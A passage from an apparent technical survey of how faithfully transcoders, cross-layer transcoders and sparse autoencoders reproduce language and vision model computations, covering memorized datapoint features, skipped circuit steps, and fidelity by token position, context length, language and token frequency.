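The output at $p$ is right, since the absolute value of 1 is 1. But the original function doesn't treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder has memorized a point that the original did not. The sparsity penalty causes this, because the datapoint feature is the only feature that has to be active at $p$, while the faithful solution needs three. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, the product of the two determined whether datapoint features appeared.

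For example, suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. At $p$ the first three numbers add up to 3, so the feature has a strength of 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.5, the correct output is (0.5, 1, 1). But the feature's strength also drops to 0.5, so on its own it lowers all three outputs, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

A slice of copies of $p$ would therefore get a perfect fidelity score with unusually few active features, which normally indicates a good explanation. Fresh random data would rarely reveal the problem. With these settings, the feature switches on only when the first three numbers add up to more than 2. If each number is nonzero a tenth of the time, about one random input in 48,000 meets this condition. A held-out sample of 1,000 inputs would contain about 50 copies of $p$ and probably no near neighbours. A slice of slightly altered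 copies would expose the problem, but it would have to be built deliberately.

Olah detects datapoint features by measuring how much more a feature contributes along $p$ than along any one of its three coordinates. A feature that outputs (1, 1, 1) contributes $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ along $p$ and 1 along each coordinate, so it scores 0.73. An ordinary feature that outputs (1, 0, 0) contributes less along $p$ than along its coordinate, so it scores zero. He calls the measure crude, and it requires knowing which point to check.

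A more general check uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the true function at $p$, the part of the Jacobian for the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the datapoint feature above, it has ones everywhere. Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two to the transcoder's training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2.$$

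This is the sum of the squared differences between the tables' corresponding entries. It is 6 here, one for each off-diagonal entry, and 0 for the correct features. Calculating the full tables for a real model would take far too much compute, but comparing their effects on random vectors takes little and gives the same result on average. In the toy model, the extra term removed the datapoint feature, but the ordinary features were still slightly inaccurate.

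Olah asks readers to treat all this with low confidence, like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. He also says the problem might be limited in practice, because a transcoder has to predict the original model's activations after every layer and so can depart from its method only within a single step. A datapoint feature in a real transcoder also needn't be a mistake, because language models very likely memorize some of their training text. If the original has memorized a passage, a faithful surrogate should have a feature for it.

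### Two steps rewritten as one

A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, has more room to depart from the original's method. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a two-layer network that computes a logical expression, (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer computes

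$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1), \end{aligned}$$

and the second layer computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a and c are +1 while b and d are −1, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If c and d are equal, then $g$, $h$ and $i$ are all 0. The second layer uses only the first layer's results.

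The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network also reconstructed the outputs perfectly, but its second-layer features read the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, as the real second layer does.

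The CLT is right on all 16 valid inputs, so no held-out subset of them could reveal the difference. Fidelity would be perfect whether we grouped the inputs by whether a is true, grouped them by how many variables are true, or scored each input separately.

Inputs between −1 and +1 might reveal the discrepancy. If a is lowered from 1 to 0.5 in the true case above, both $e$ and $i$ drop to 0.5 in the original. Suppose the lookup feature for this case adds up a − b + c − d, switches on when the total is above 3, and writes a quarter of the total. Its total falls from 4 to 3.5, so it gives 0.875 for $i$. But the original was only meant to take true or false inputs, so a researcher would have to go outside the task to find this difference. Even this could fail with a different surrogate, since two methods can agree on every possible input. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from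 1 to n one at a time while another computes n(n + 1)/2, and no set of test cases could distinguish them by their answers.

An intervention partway through the calculation distinguishes the original network from the CLT. If we set $e$ to zero in the true case, the original's second layer has only $g$ left, and $i$ falls to 0. The CLT computes $i$ from features that read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ before the change, so its value stays at 1. The researchers confirmed that cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the original network.

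A surrogate matches the original's behaviour on a slice if it gives the same outputs there. It matches the mechanism if its intermediate steps correspond to the original's, so that altering a step in one has the same effect as altering its counterpart in the other. A large gap in behaviour on any slice is good evidence that the mechanisms differ, but finding no gap on any slice doesn't establish that they are the same.

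People often use circuit tracing to find out whether a model works an answer out or recalls it. Here, using the CLT leads to the wrong conclusion about this, even though it reproduces every output. The difference in mechanism could reasonably be considered harmless if the aim were only to predict outputs.

The paper attributes the problem to the sparsity penalty, as Olah does, although the details differ. A penalty that counts active features doesn't increase when an early feature writes to more layers. The penalty in Anthropic's recipe does increase, but it uses the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would have a total penalty of 4. A shortcut from an early layer therefore has a smaller penalty than a chain of features that follows the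 real steps. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's decoder separately, but hadn't yet trained a CLT that way.

They also point out that 16 inputs are few enough to memorize. With many more inputs, a lookup table may need too many features to be practical, and the CLT might then have to follow the real steps.

### Signs of the same problems in language models

These experiments can establish a cause. Olah could make the datapoint feature appear or disappear by changing two settings, and in the logical network it was clear which step the CLT had skipped. But we can't use them to estimate how large the resulting gaps are in a large language model, because the experimenters chose the 5% repetition rate and the 16 inputs.

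In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Every MLP output is then the sum of at most eight known vectors, one from each active neuron. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer with as many features as the MLP had neurons and the same limit of eight active at a time, so its design allowed it to copy the MLP exactly.

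The transcoder's reconstruction error, on a normalised scale, was only 0.01. Yet when Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron's output vector with the closest one in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer did worse, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and in two other designs. Part of the mismatch may come from rarely used neurons, which count as much as any others in the similarity score but barely affect the reconstruction error. Still, a dictionary quite unlike the real one gave an error of only 1%, and it did so on natural language, not just on lists of random numbers.

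Nobody knows the true units in ordinary language models, but a surrogate's Jacobian can still be compared with that of the component it replaces. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of one of Google's transcoders and the MLP it replaces in Gemma 3 4B. They found that most of the agreement came from "neuron features", whose input and output weights both closely follow those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these account for more than half of all feature activations. The remaining features matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly, which could mean that they reproduce its outputs in some other way.

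Olah's note suggests another explanation for a poor Jacobian match. If a model spreads a concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, those other concepts interfere with the Jacobian, and a good transcoder should not reproduce that interference. We would therefore expect a poor match from either a wrong mechanism or a correct feature that spans many neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add that features other than neuron features tend not to recur when they retrain a transcoder from a different random start, as one would expect of features that don't reflect anything in the model. Their counts support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run, and 78% of those were neuron features. In one with a million features, about 22,000 had a match, and only 48% of those were neuron features.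 Larger transcoders may be finding some stable structure that single neurons don't capture.

The evidence that CLTs skip steps in real models is also indirect. The researchers who built the logical network trained a CLT on GPT-2, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers of active features in every layer. This difference is consistent with early CLT features doing computation that later features would otherwise do.

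A larger CLT has a less lopsided profile. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base with a fixed budget of 360 active features per token, which the CLT could distribute freely over 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8 features, compared with 10 under an even split, even though it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues consider the early surplus consistent with extra decoders using little of the budget. But the allocation was highest in layer 16, and over layers 5 to 27 it closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. Their JumpReLU version also peaked in layer 16. An early surplus also doesn't prove that the CLT skipped anything, because sharing one feature among layers that really do repeat the same work would produce the same surplus.

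The clearest practical disagreement between per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) concerns the MIT License, a standard software licence that appears word for word in many code files. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders showed two groups of features behind this prediction, one for words related to selling and one for present-tense verbs. The verb features also responded to lists of verbs in other text. Weakening them pushed the model from "sell" towards "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these verb features in a CLT for the same model. The CLT's circuit ran almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, as if the model had memorized the passage.

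The steering result supports the per-layer account, since steering the verb features changes the model's output on text it can't have memorized. The researchers don't regard this as proof, because Gemma may still use a lookup table for the licence. In that case, the CLT is right and the per-layer transcoders have added steps that Gemma doesn't perform.

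## Fidelity by token position

Fidelity is easy to break down by token position, since every token has a position and no labeling is needed. The results are harder to interpret because attention carries errors forward. If a surrogate gets one token's activation wrong, the model's predictions at later tokens can suffer more than its prediction at that token.

The position where an error occurs may therefore differ from the position where it does damage. Let $D_{ij}$ be the rise in loss at position $j$ when the surrogate replaces the activation at position $i$ and nowhere else. Attention in a language model only runs backwards, so $D_{ij}$ is zero whenever $j$ comes before $i$. If the effects simply add up, splicing in the surrogate at every position gives position $j$ a delta loss of

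$$\Delta_j \approx \sum_{i \le j} D_{ij}.$$

A plot of delta loss by position shows these sums, but it doesn't show which earlier positions caused the damage. To find out, we have to replace one position $i$ at a time and add up the damage at that position and all later ones, $\sum_{j \ge i} D_{ij}$.

Suppose a text has three tokens. Using the surrogate at the first position alone raises the loss by 0.01 nats at that position and by 0.10 at each of the other two. Using it at the second alone adds 0.05 at the second position and 0.01 at the third, and using it at the third alone adds 0.05 there. When the surrogate is used at all three, the delta losses by position are 0.01, 0.15 and 0.16. The error at the first position caused 0.21 of the 0.32 total, even though the delta loss measured there is the smallest.

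Squared error and FVU measure the surrogate's error at position $i$, where it occurs, while delta loss and KL measure its effect on the prediction at position $j$. The layer determines how far apart these positions can be. An error at the bottom of the network can pass through every attention component above it, but an error after the last attention component affects only the prediction at its own position.

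### The first token and attention sinks

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has an early example of a token position with low reconstruction error but poor downstream loss. The SAEs were trained on contexts of 64 tokens, and the first token was by far the easiest to reconstruct as measured by FVU. Its activations also had norms more than ten times those at other positions, except in GPT-2's earliest layers and its last one. At the layers with these very large norms, replacing the activations with their reconstructions gave significantly worse loss and KL at the first position than at other positions.

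A small relative error on a very long vector is still a large absolute error. If the squared error is 1% of the squared length, the error is 10% of the length. For an ordinary activation of length 100, that is an error of 10. For a first-token activation of length 2,000, it is an error of 200, twice the length of an ordinary activation. The error may do little harm while the long component is present, because each later layer rescales its input to a standard length before using it. But the OpenAI researchers suggest that the model may subtract the long component at the final layer, when only the prediction at that position is left to make. If it does, the error of 200 remains, while the rest of the activation is only of ordinary length.

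What is the long component for? The researchers' hypothesis is that it matters for predictions at other tokens, and they point to earlier research describing these activations as resting states for attention. An attention component has several heads, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over the current token and the ones before it. The weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$ is

$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{s_{ji}}}{\sum_{k \le j} e^{s_{jk}}},$$

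where the score $s_{ji}$ measures how well token $i$ matches what the head is looking for at position $j$. Because the weights have to add up to 1, a head can't simply read nothing. When the text contains nothing useful to it, a head often puts most of its weight on the first token, which contributes little to the output. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

An error at the attention sink, here the first token, could disturb every head that puts most of its weight there. Suppose a head at position 60 gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and the other tokens a combined 0.10. If the surrogate's error lowers the first token's score by 2, the ratio of its weight to theirs falls from 9 to $9e^{-2} \approx 1.2$. The first token's weight drops to 0.55, and the others' combined weight rises to 0.45, four and a half times what it was. The same could happen at every later position.

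The OpenAI results are consistent with this account but don't test it directly, since the extra loss is at the first position. A direct test would replace only the first token and score all the others. Delisle and Tan's experiment on Qwen provides some support, since deleting the direction that dominates massive activations more than tripled the loss, but they removed a direction rather than replacing a position.

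Many developers leave start-of-sequence markers out of both training and scoring. *Gemma Scope* did so, and for its SAEs on a chat model it also excluded the tokens that open the user's turn, which have unusually large activations and are identical in every document. This makes sense for FVU, which a few very large activations would otherwise dominate. For delta loss, however, masking the start token removes only the damage at that token, $D_{11}$. Scores at later positions still include the effects of replacing the start token's activation, unless the original activation is left in place. Papers that report delta loss should therefore specify whether the SAE replaced that activation. An SAE trained without start tokens can't be expected to reconstruct their activations well, so it is better to leave the start token's activation unchanged when splicing the SAE into a whole prompt.

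### Error within the training length

After the first token, reconstruction generally gets harder. The OpenAI researchers found that error rose with position over their 64 tokens and suggested that later activations contain more features, because the model has more text to keep track of.

In 2024, *Gemma Scope* gave the most detailed curves of this kind among the large public releases of the time. They cover 1,024 positions in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, for SAEs with about 131,000 features. At all three sites, squared error starts close to zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. After that the sites differ:

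| Site | Squared error after the first few tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention output | Keeps rising, but is almost flat after about 100 tokens |
| MLP output | Peaks at around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

The team found similarly shaped curves for other layers, dictionary widths and levels of sparsity, and for its other models. It speculates that attention does most of its processing when there is a lot of earlier text to draw on, while MLPs work more locally, for example by recognizing short runs of words, and need little context. That would explain why the MLP curve peaks so early. The residual stream contains the output of both, so it would make sense for its curve to fall between theirs.

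The training objective probably isn't responsible for the low error at the start of the context. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives the usual loss for single-token SAEs as the squared error averaged over all non-padding positions, equally weighted. In a context of 1,024 tokens, the first ten positions carry about 1% of the weight. Training puts little pressure on the SAE to reconstruct them well, so the error is more likely low because those activations are easy to reconstruct.

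Activations at early positions may also be easier to reconstruct because they depend on fewer tokens and so vary less. An activation at the second position can depend on only two tokens and perhaps a start marker. The Gemma Scope curves show squared error without dividing by the variance at each position, and dividing by it can reverse which position looks worse. For example, if the error is 5 at the second position and 20 at position 500, but the variances are 20 and 100, then the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0.25 at the second position and 0.20 at position 500.

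Delta loss would be more informative, and Gemma Scope plotted it by position, but the measurements were so noisy that any robust effect was hard to make out. The noise is unsurprising, given the standard error of about 0.011 nats estimated earlier for a single position. There were signs of slightly lower delta loss at the first few tokens, mostly for residual-stream SAEs. Grouping positions would reduce the noise. Positions 3 to 10 together have 16,384 tokens, which would lower the standard error to about 0.004 nats if the tokens were independent, though neighbouring tokens in the same document are not quite independent.

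If delta loss really is lower for early tokens, it may be for reasons other than good reconstruction. The sum for position 3 includes errors from only three positions, compared with 500 for position 500. Early tokens are also harder to predict, and a surrogate can do less harm to an already poor prediction. A fair comparison of early and late tokens would have to hold difficulty fixed and replace the same number of preceding tokens in each case.

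The shape of the curves matters for circuit tracing because the prompts are usually short. "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" is only about ten tokens long, so all of it falls where the curves are steepest. About 90% of the tokens in a 1,024-token evaluation come after position 100, so the pooled score is a poor guide to fidelity on such a prompt. Going by the Gemma Scope curves, the pooled squared error for attention and residual-stream SAEs is higher than their error on a ten-token prompt. For MLP SAEs it may be slightly lower, since their error peaks at about the tenth token.

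### Beyond the training length

All of these curves stop at the length of the training contexts, and testing beyond that length can change the loss a lot. In 2024, two researchers got very different losses from the same public SAEs for GPT-2 small. One had tested them on contexts of 128 tokens, the length used in training, and the other on contexts of any length. When the second researcher restricted his test to 128 tokens, the results agreed. He suggested publishing both numbers, since the loss at 128 tokens is a fair test of what the SAEs learned, and the loss at any length is what people will get if they use the SAEs without limiting the context.

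A follow-up the same year ran about 100,000 tokens of web text through GPT-2 in contexts of 1,024 tokens and scored the same SAEs at each position. The number of active features, the reconstruction error and the delta loss were reasonable up to position 128 but rose sharply after it. The increases were largest in the early layers, roughly the first to the fourth. Activations had slightly smaller norms at late positions than at early ones, so their size couldn't explain the failure.

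The researchers first looked only at positions that were powers of two, and all those after 128 seemed equally bad. The full curve showed that the SAEs near the top of the network stayed faithful until about position 200, while the one at the very bottom failed as soon as it passed the training length. The 100,000 tokens made up only about 98 contexts, so each point on the curve is an average over about 98 tokens. That is too few to compare neighbouring positions, but enough to see a change this large.

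GPT-2's way of representing position is an obvious suspect. The model has a separate learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the vector for the token:

$$x = e_{\text{token}} + p_{\text{position}}.$$

In an SAE at this site, a feature with encoder weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches on when $w \cdot e + w \cdot p + b$ is large enough. Training on 128-token contexts adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the feature responds to the right tokens at positions 1 to 128. Training does not control $w \cdot p$ at later positions, such as 129 or 600. If $w \cdot p$ is large there, the feature switches on for unrelated tokens.

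Another group of researchers checked this in 2024 with an SAE for this site. Since the input is a sum of one token vector and one position vector, they could compute every possible input and see which features responded. Of the 24,576 features, about 50 tracked position. Most of these covered a range of neighbouring positions, whose vectors are very similar. Beyond position 128, the positional features responded as if the token were much earlier in the text. Some token features also responded incorrectly. One that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responded to the word fragment "leep" late in the context. The reconstruction was significantly worse than a random vector of similar length.

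The SAE had no features for the new position vectors, so it couldn't reconstruct them. It also couldn't prevent them from interfering with features it had already learned.

Position vectors are a less certain explanation for the failures in later layers. One of the follow-up's researchers pointed out that activations in the first layers are about ten times smaller than those in later layers, so the position vector is a small part of what a later SAE receives. Another possibility is that an encoder learns to filter out the noise in familiar activations but does this badly on unfamiliar ones, whatever makes them unfamiliar. As a test, a commenter proposed leaving the position vector out of the SAE's reconstruction and adding the true one back afterwards.

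Even a small position vector can push many features over their thresholds at once. If 0.5% of 24,576 features switched on by mistake, about 120 extra features would be active, compared with the 10 to 60 normally active in an SAE of this kind. Position also remains detectable well above the first layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that in SAEs three quarters of the way up GPT-2, the two most frequently active features both followed position. One was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in the context. The other was active on about 35% and, excluding the first position, became less active later in the context. A third responded strongly to the first token, always with nearly the same strength, and weakly to many later tokens for no discernible reason. The paper attributes the weak responses to interference.

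Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, offers a comparison. Its models use rotary position encodings, which add nothing to the residual stream. Instead, each attention head rotates the query $q_j$ (what it is looking for at position $j$) and the key $k_i$ (what token $i$ has to offer) by angles proportional to their positions. Up to a constant, the score becomes

$$s_{ji} = q_j^{\top} R_{\,i-j}\, k_i,$$

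where $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The researcher who had tested on longer contexts looked at one of his own SAEs, for an early layer of Pythia-70M. It had also trained on at most 128 tokens, yet its error didn't jump at longer contexts.

He listed two possible reasons, the rotary encoding and his training on sequences of varying length, with the short ones padded on the left. The GPT-2 SAEs had neither, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered. The developer of the GPT-2 SAEs thought the problem came from learned positions combined with short training contexts, and that changing either would fix it. Delisle and Tan's comparison of context lengths for Pythia-160M fits the rotary explanation, since outside the dominant direction the SAE did no worse on long contexts. A cleaner test would be to train SAEs on GPT-2 with longer contexts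 and on Pythia with a fixed length of 128, changing one thing at a time.

Most language models now use rotary encodings or a relative of them, so the GPT-2 failure is mostly historical. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the first large release to check a more modern model, found a much milder problem. It trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B on contexts of 1,024 tokens and tested two of them, both on the residual stream of layer 15, at up to 8,192 tokens. The test used 166 long documents from L-Eval, a long-context benchmark, totalling about 1.3 million tokens. Over the last 1,024 positions, the squared error averaged 0.0086, 12% more than on the training data. The number of active features rose from 50 to 55, and the deterioration had levelled off by the end.

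If an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained on ordinary text, a 12% increase raises that to about 34%. That seems tolerable, and far milder than what happened in GPT-2. Part of the increase might come from the kind of text rather than token position, since He and colleagues took the training data from a general web corpus and the long documents from a benchmark. Comparing early and late positions within the same documents would separate the two effects.

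The Llama test measured reconstruction and sparsity, not damage to the output. Attention can pick up more earlier errors as the number of tokens grows, and a 12% rise in squared error doesn't show how those errors combine. The test also covered only one layer of one model, so it is weak evidence about the long reasoning traces that current models write before they answer. A trace can be far longer than 8,192 tokens, and the model wrote it itself, whereas these SAEs were trained on web pages. To check a surrogate for work on traces, one would compare the KL at early and late positions of the same traces while holding the original model's entropy fixed, because a model that is restating an earlier step is usually easy to match.

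### Replacing one token or every token

Whether errors at many positions reinforce each other is a question that one can test by replacing a single token. Another 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small did this while looking into an odd finding. SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size did. For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the random version was

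$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \|x - \hat{x}\|\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction of length 1. The two replacements are equally far from the original, so squared error can't distinguish them. Over 2 million tokens, in sequences of 128, the SAE version of the residual stream gave a KL between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high as the random version, depending on the layer. For attention outputs the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7.

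One possible explanation is that SAE errors at different tokens point the same way. Suppose an attention head reads equally from 100 tokens, each with an error of length 1. The average error has length 1 if the errors are identical, but only about 0.1 if they point in unrelated directions, because they mostly cancel. If SAE errors do point the same way, replacing every token would exaggerate the difference between them and random errors.

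The researcher therefore replaced only token 32 and measured KL there and at the next 16 tokens, averaged over 16,000 sequences. KL was lower for both versions, as expected with one error instead of 128. But the SAE version's KL was still more than twice the random version's at tokens 32 and 33, except at token 33 when the replacement was in layer 11, the last layer, where little attention remains to carry an error forward. The gap persisted at later tokens, and its size depended on the layer. Accumulation across positions therefore can't fully explain the gap, although the ratios with every token replaced are consistent with it contributing.

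These averages hide large variation between tokens. The researcher also compared SAE reconstructions of single tokens at position 48 with 500 random replacements each. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random replacement, and many others did far more. The gap between SAE and random damage was related to position, but the best predictor was whether the same token had a large gap in other layers. Token frequency made no difference. So some tokens are hard for SAEs throughout the network, and grouping results by position alone won't identify them.

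The random baseline can also skew the comparison. Another researcher ran a partial replication on the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers, matching the angle of the error instead of its size, and found that random errors in GPT-2's first attention layer were very damaging. An SAE there could look good by comparison while doing considerable harm.

Some newer SAE designs give errors a second route between positions. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an SAE that adds only about 20 new feature activations at each token but reconstructs the token from a running state, which also contains what is left of earlier activations. A feature that switches on by mistake can therefore affect the reconstruction of later tokens directly, without passing through the model's attention. Most of the leftovers are small and contribute little, so this may not matter much in practice.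 But with such an SAE, even the reconstruction error at one position can depend on earlier tokens, and replacing a single token means deciding what to do about the state it inherits.

### The class token in vision transformers

Token position has a different meaning in vision transformers, and the contrast between error and damage is unusually clear in these models. They cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Many add a class token, which has no patch of its own and collects information from the others through attention. Every token can attend to every other, so there is no earlier or later token. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the class token's final activation represents the whole image. CLIP classifies an image by comparing that activation with its representations of the possible labels and picking the closest.

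In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on all the tokens of two CLIP models, then used them to replace the MLPs for the class token only, the patches only, or all tokens. Errors from one replaced layer passed on to the next. The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B/32, the model with the smaller patch grid, on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, using CLTs with 128 active features per token. The original model scores 80.42%.

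| Tokens replaced | Layers 10–11 | Layers 7–11 | Layers 3–11 | Layers 0–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 80.72% | 80.72% | 80.78% | 80.86% |
| Patches only | 80.46% | 80.18% | 75.26% | 68.74% |
| All tokens | 80.58% | 80.44% | 75.36% | 68.90% |

Replacing every MLP with its surrogate at the class token leaves accuracy almost unchanged. Replacing them at the patch tokens lowers accuracy by nearly 12 points, and also replacing them at the class token makes no further difference. Although the model's prediction is computed from the class token, nearly all the error there comes from replacing the MLPs at the patch tokens.

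Replacing the late layers is harmless partly because of the architecture. After the last attention component, changes to a patch can't reach the class token. So when the CLT replaces layers 10 and 11 for the patches only, errors in layer 11 can't affect the answer, and errors in layer 10 can affect it only through the attention in layer 11. Good accuracy in these columns is therefore weak evidence that the CLT has reproduced the late patch computations.

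Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that their CLTs' structure explains this difference. The CLT builds the class token's final activation from contributions across many layers, so an error in any one of them might matter less. It rebuilds a patch mainly from features in the same layer, so an error there has more effect. Their own comparison with per-layer transcoders counts against this explanation. Per-layer transcoders use no contributions from other layers, yet replacing the class token's MLPs with them in every layer gave 80.46% on the same test, again almost the same as the original.

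A simpler explanation is the number of patches. At CLIP's usual image size, ViT-B/32 has 49 patches and one class token, so the second row of the table involves 49 times as many replacements as the first. But the number of tokens can't be the only factor, because the other model, ViT-B/16, has 196 patches, and replacing all their MLPs lowered its accuracy only from 84.34% to 81.40%. Its CLT was also more accurate, explaining about 95% of the variance on average, compared with 90% for ViT-B/32. Replacing one patch at a time would be a fairer comparison with the class token.

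Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of fidelity. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, one type of CLT raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 61.65% to 63.18% when it replaced the patches' MLPs in layers 7 to 11. At least 1.5% of the images therefore received a different label, and accuracy could stay the same despite just as many changes if corrections and new errors cancelled out. When the researchers replaced only the final layer, they measured KL, which stayed below 0.011 nats on all three datasets. For the class token across all 12 layers, they report accuracy rather than KL, so we don't know how closely the CLT matches the original model's label probabilities there.

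## Fidelity by kind of text

Language, subject and format also affect fidelity, partly because an SAE's training text contains much more of some kinds of writing than of others. *Gemma Scope* reports delta loss separately for parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text that differs from the SAEs' own training data. Gemma Scope 2 has no such breakdown. Of the parts tested, delta loss was lowest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of computer-generated maths questions with answers, and highest on Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. The team conjectures that the maths questions are easy because they are so formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs trained mostly on English.

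Delta loss on maths questions can be low even when the SAE damages the model's ability to do maths, because most of the tokens don't require any. In "What is 37 plus 48?", the wording comes from a template and is easy to predict. The digits in the question are random, so no model can predict them. A surrogate can hardly do worse than the original on either. Only the answer depends on the calculation. Suppose a problem has 20 tokens, two of which are the answer, and the surrogate raises the loss by 0.50 nats on each answer token and by 0.01 on each of the others. The average increase is only 0.059 nats, but the probability of the full answer falls to 37% of its original value.

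Delta loss can also be low because the original model can't solve the problem. If the original guesses a digit, its loss is about ln 10, or 2.30 nats. A surrogate that has lost all the numbers in the question would also guess and have the same loss, so delta loss would be zero.

The Europarl result probably reflects a real weakness of the SAEs. A surrogate usually adds a lot of loss only where the original predicts well, so Gemma 2 presumably handles these languages reasonably well and the SAEs lose some of that ability. Measuring loss per token may understate the problem, because tokenizers tend to split text in other languages into more tokens than English text. If a sentence takes 30 tokens in English and 60 in Greek, a delta loss of 0.10 nats per token adds up to 3 nats in English and 6 in Greek.

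*Gemma Scope* gives a single score for the whole of Europarl, so we can't tell whether the SAEs do badly on every language or only on the rarer ones. Scoring each language separately would answer this, and the subject matter would stay the same across languages because Europarl contains translations of the same speeches.

### Common and rare tokens

An SAE's training objective strongly favours accuracy on frequent text. Lowering the squared error by 1 on a token that makes up 5% of the text improves the training loss as much as lowering it by 50,000 on a token that occurs once in a million. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) looked for the effects of this imbalance in a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small. They gave the model single tokens, each preceded only by a start marker, and compared the SAEs' errors with how often each token appears in web text.

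Dooms and Wilhelm found that reconstruction error fell as token frequency rose in all three layers they plotted, and that common tokens also needed fewer active features. The pattern was weaker for pairs of tokens, perhaps because rare pairs often consist of common tokens. In layer 8, 76% of the features could be activated by a single token. They estimate that between 35% and 45% of features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. A minority of features didn't respond to any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these seemed to represent more interesting meanings.

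Their remedy is to store a separate vector for every token in the vocabulary and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

The vector for token $t$ starts as the model's activation for that token alone, and training then adjusts it. The features no longer have to identify the token, so they can represent its context. In GPT-2, this gave the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. In three layers of Pythia-1.4B, splicing in ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 7.6%, 8.1% and 15.5%, compared with 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1% for SAEs with the lookup table. Those SAEs had trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with more training. The scores are also pooled, so they don't show whether rare tokens gained most.

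In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, token frequency made no difference to how much more harm an SAE error does than a random error of the same size. Rare tokens could still have larger errors, because the experiment compared only errors of equal size.

### Whether larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

A larger SAE has more features to spare for rare text, so one might expect it to catch up on the tokens that a smaller SAE reconstructs badly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same tokens. They used 300 stretches of text from the Pile and dropped the first 200 tokens of each to reduce the effect of position. For pairs of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they then tried to predict the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the smaller one's by a constant:

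$$\|e_{\text{large}}\|^2 \approx c\,\|e_{\text{small}}\|^2.$$

The predictions were accurate, though less so when the two SAEs differed more in size. If the rule held exactly and a small SAE had average squared errors of 10 on English and 20 on Greek, a larger one might have errors of 7 and 14. The fidelity gap would shrink from 10 to 7, but the error on Greek would still be twice the error on English. Engels and colleagues didn't label tokens by language or source, so we don't know how well the rule holds for any particular kind of text.

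They could also predict the size of the error from the original activation. They fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, to the squared error on 150,000 tokens and tested it on 97,000 others. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the probes accounted for 70% to 95% of the variance in squared error in most layers, but did worse in the first and last few layers. Predicting the full error vector, including its direction, was harder, and probes accounted for 15% to 72% of its variance.

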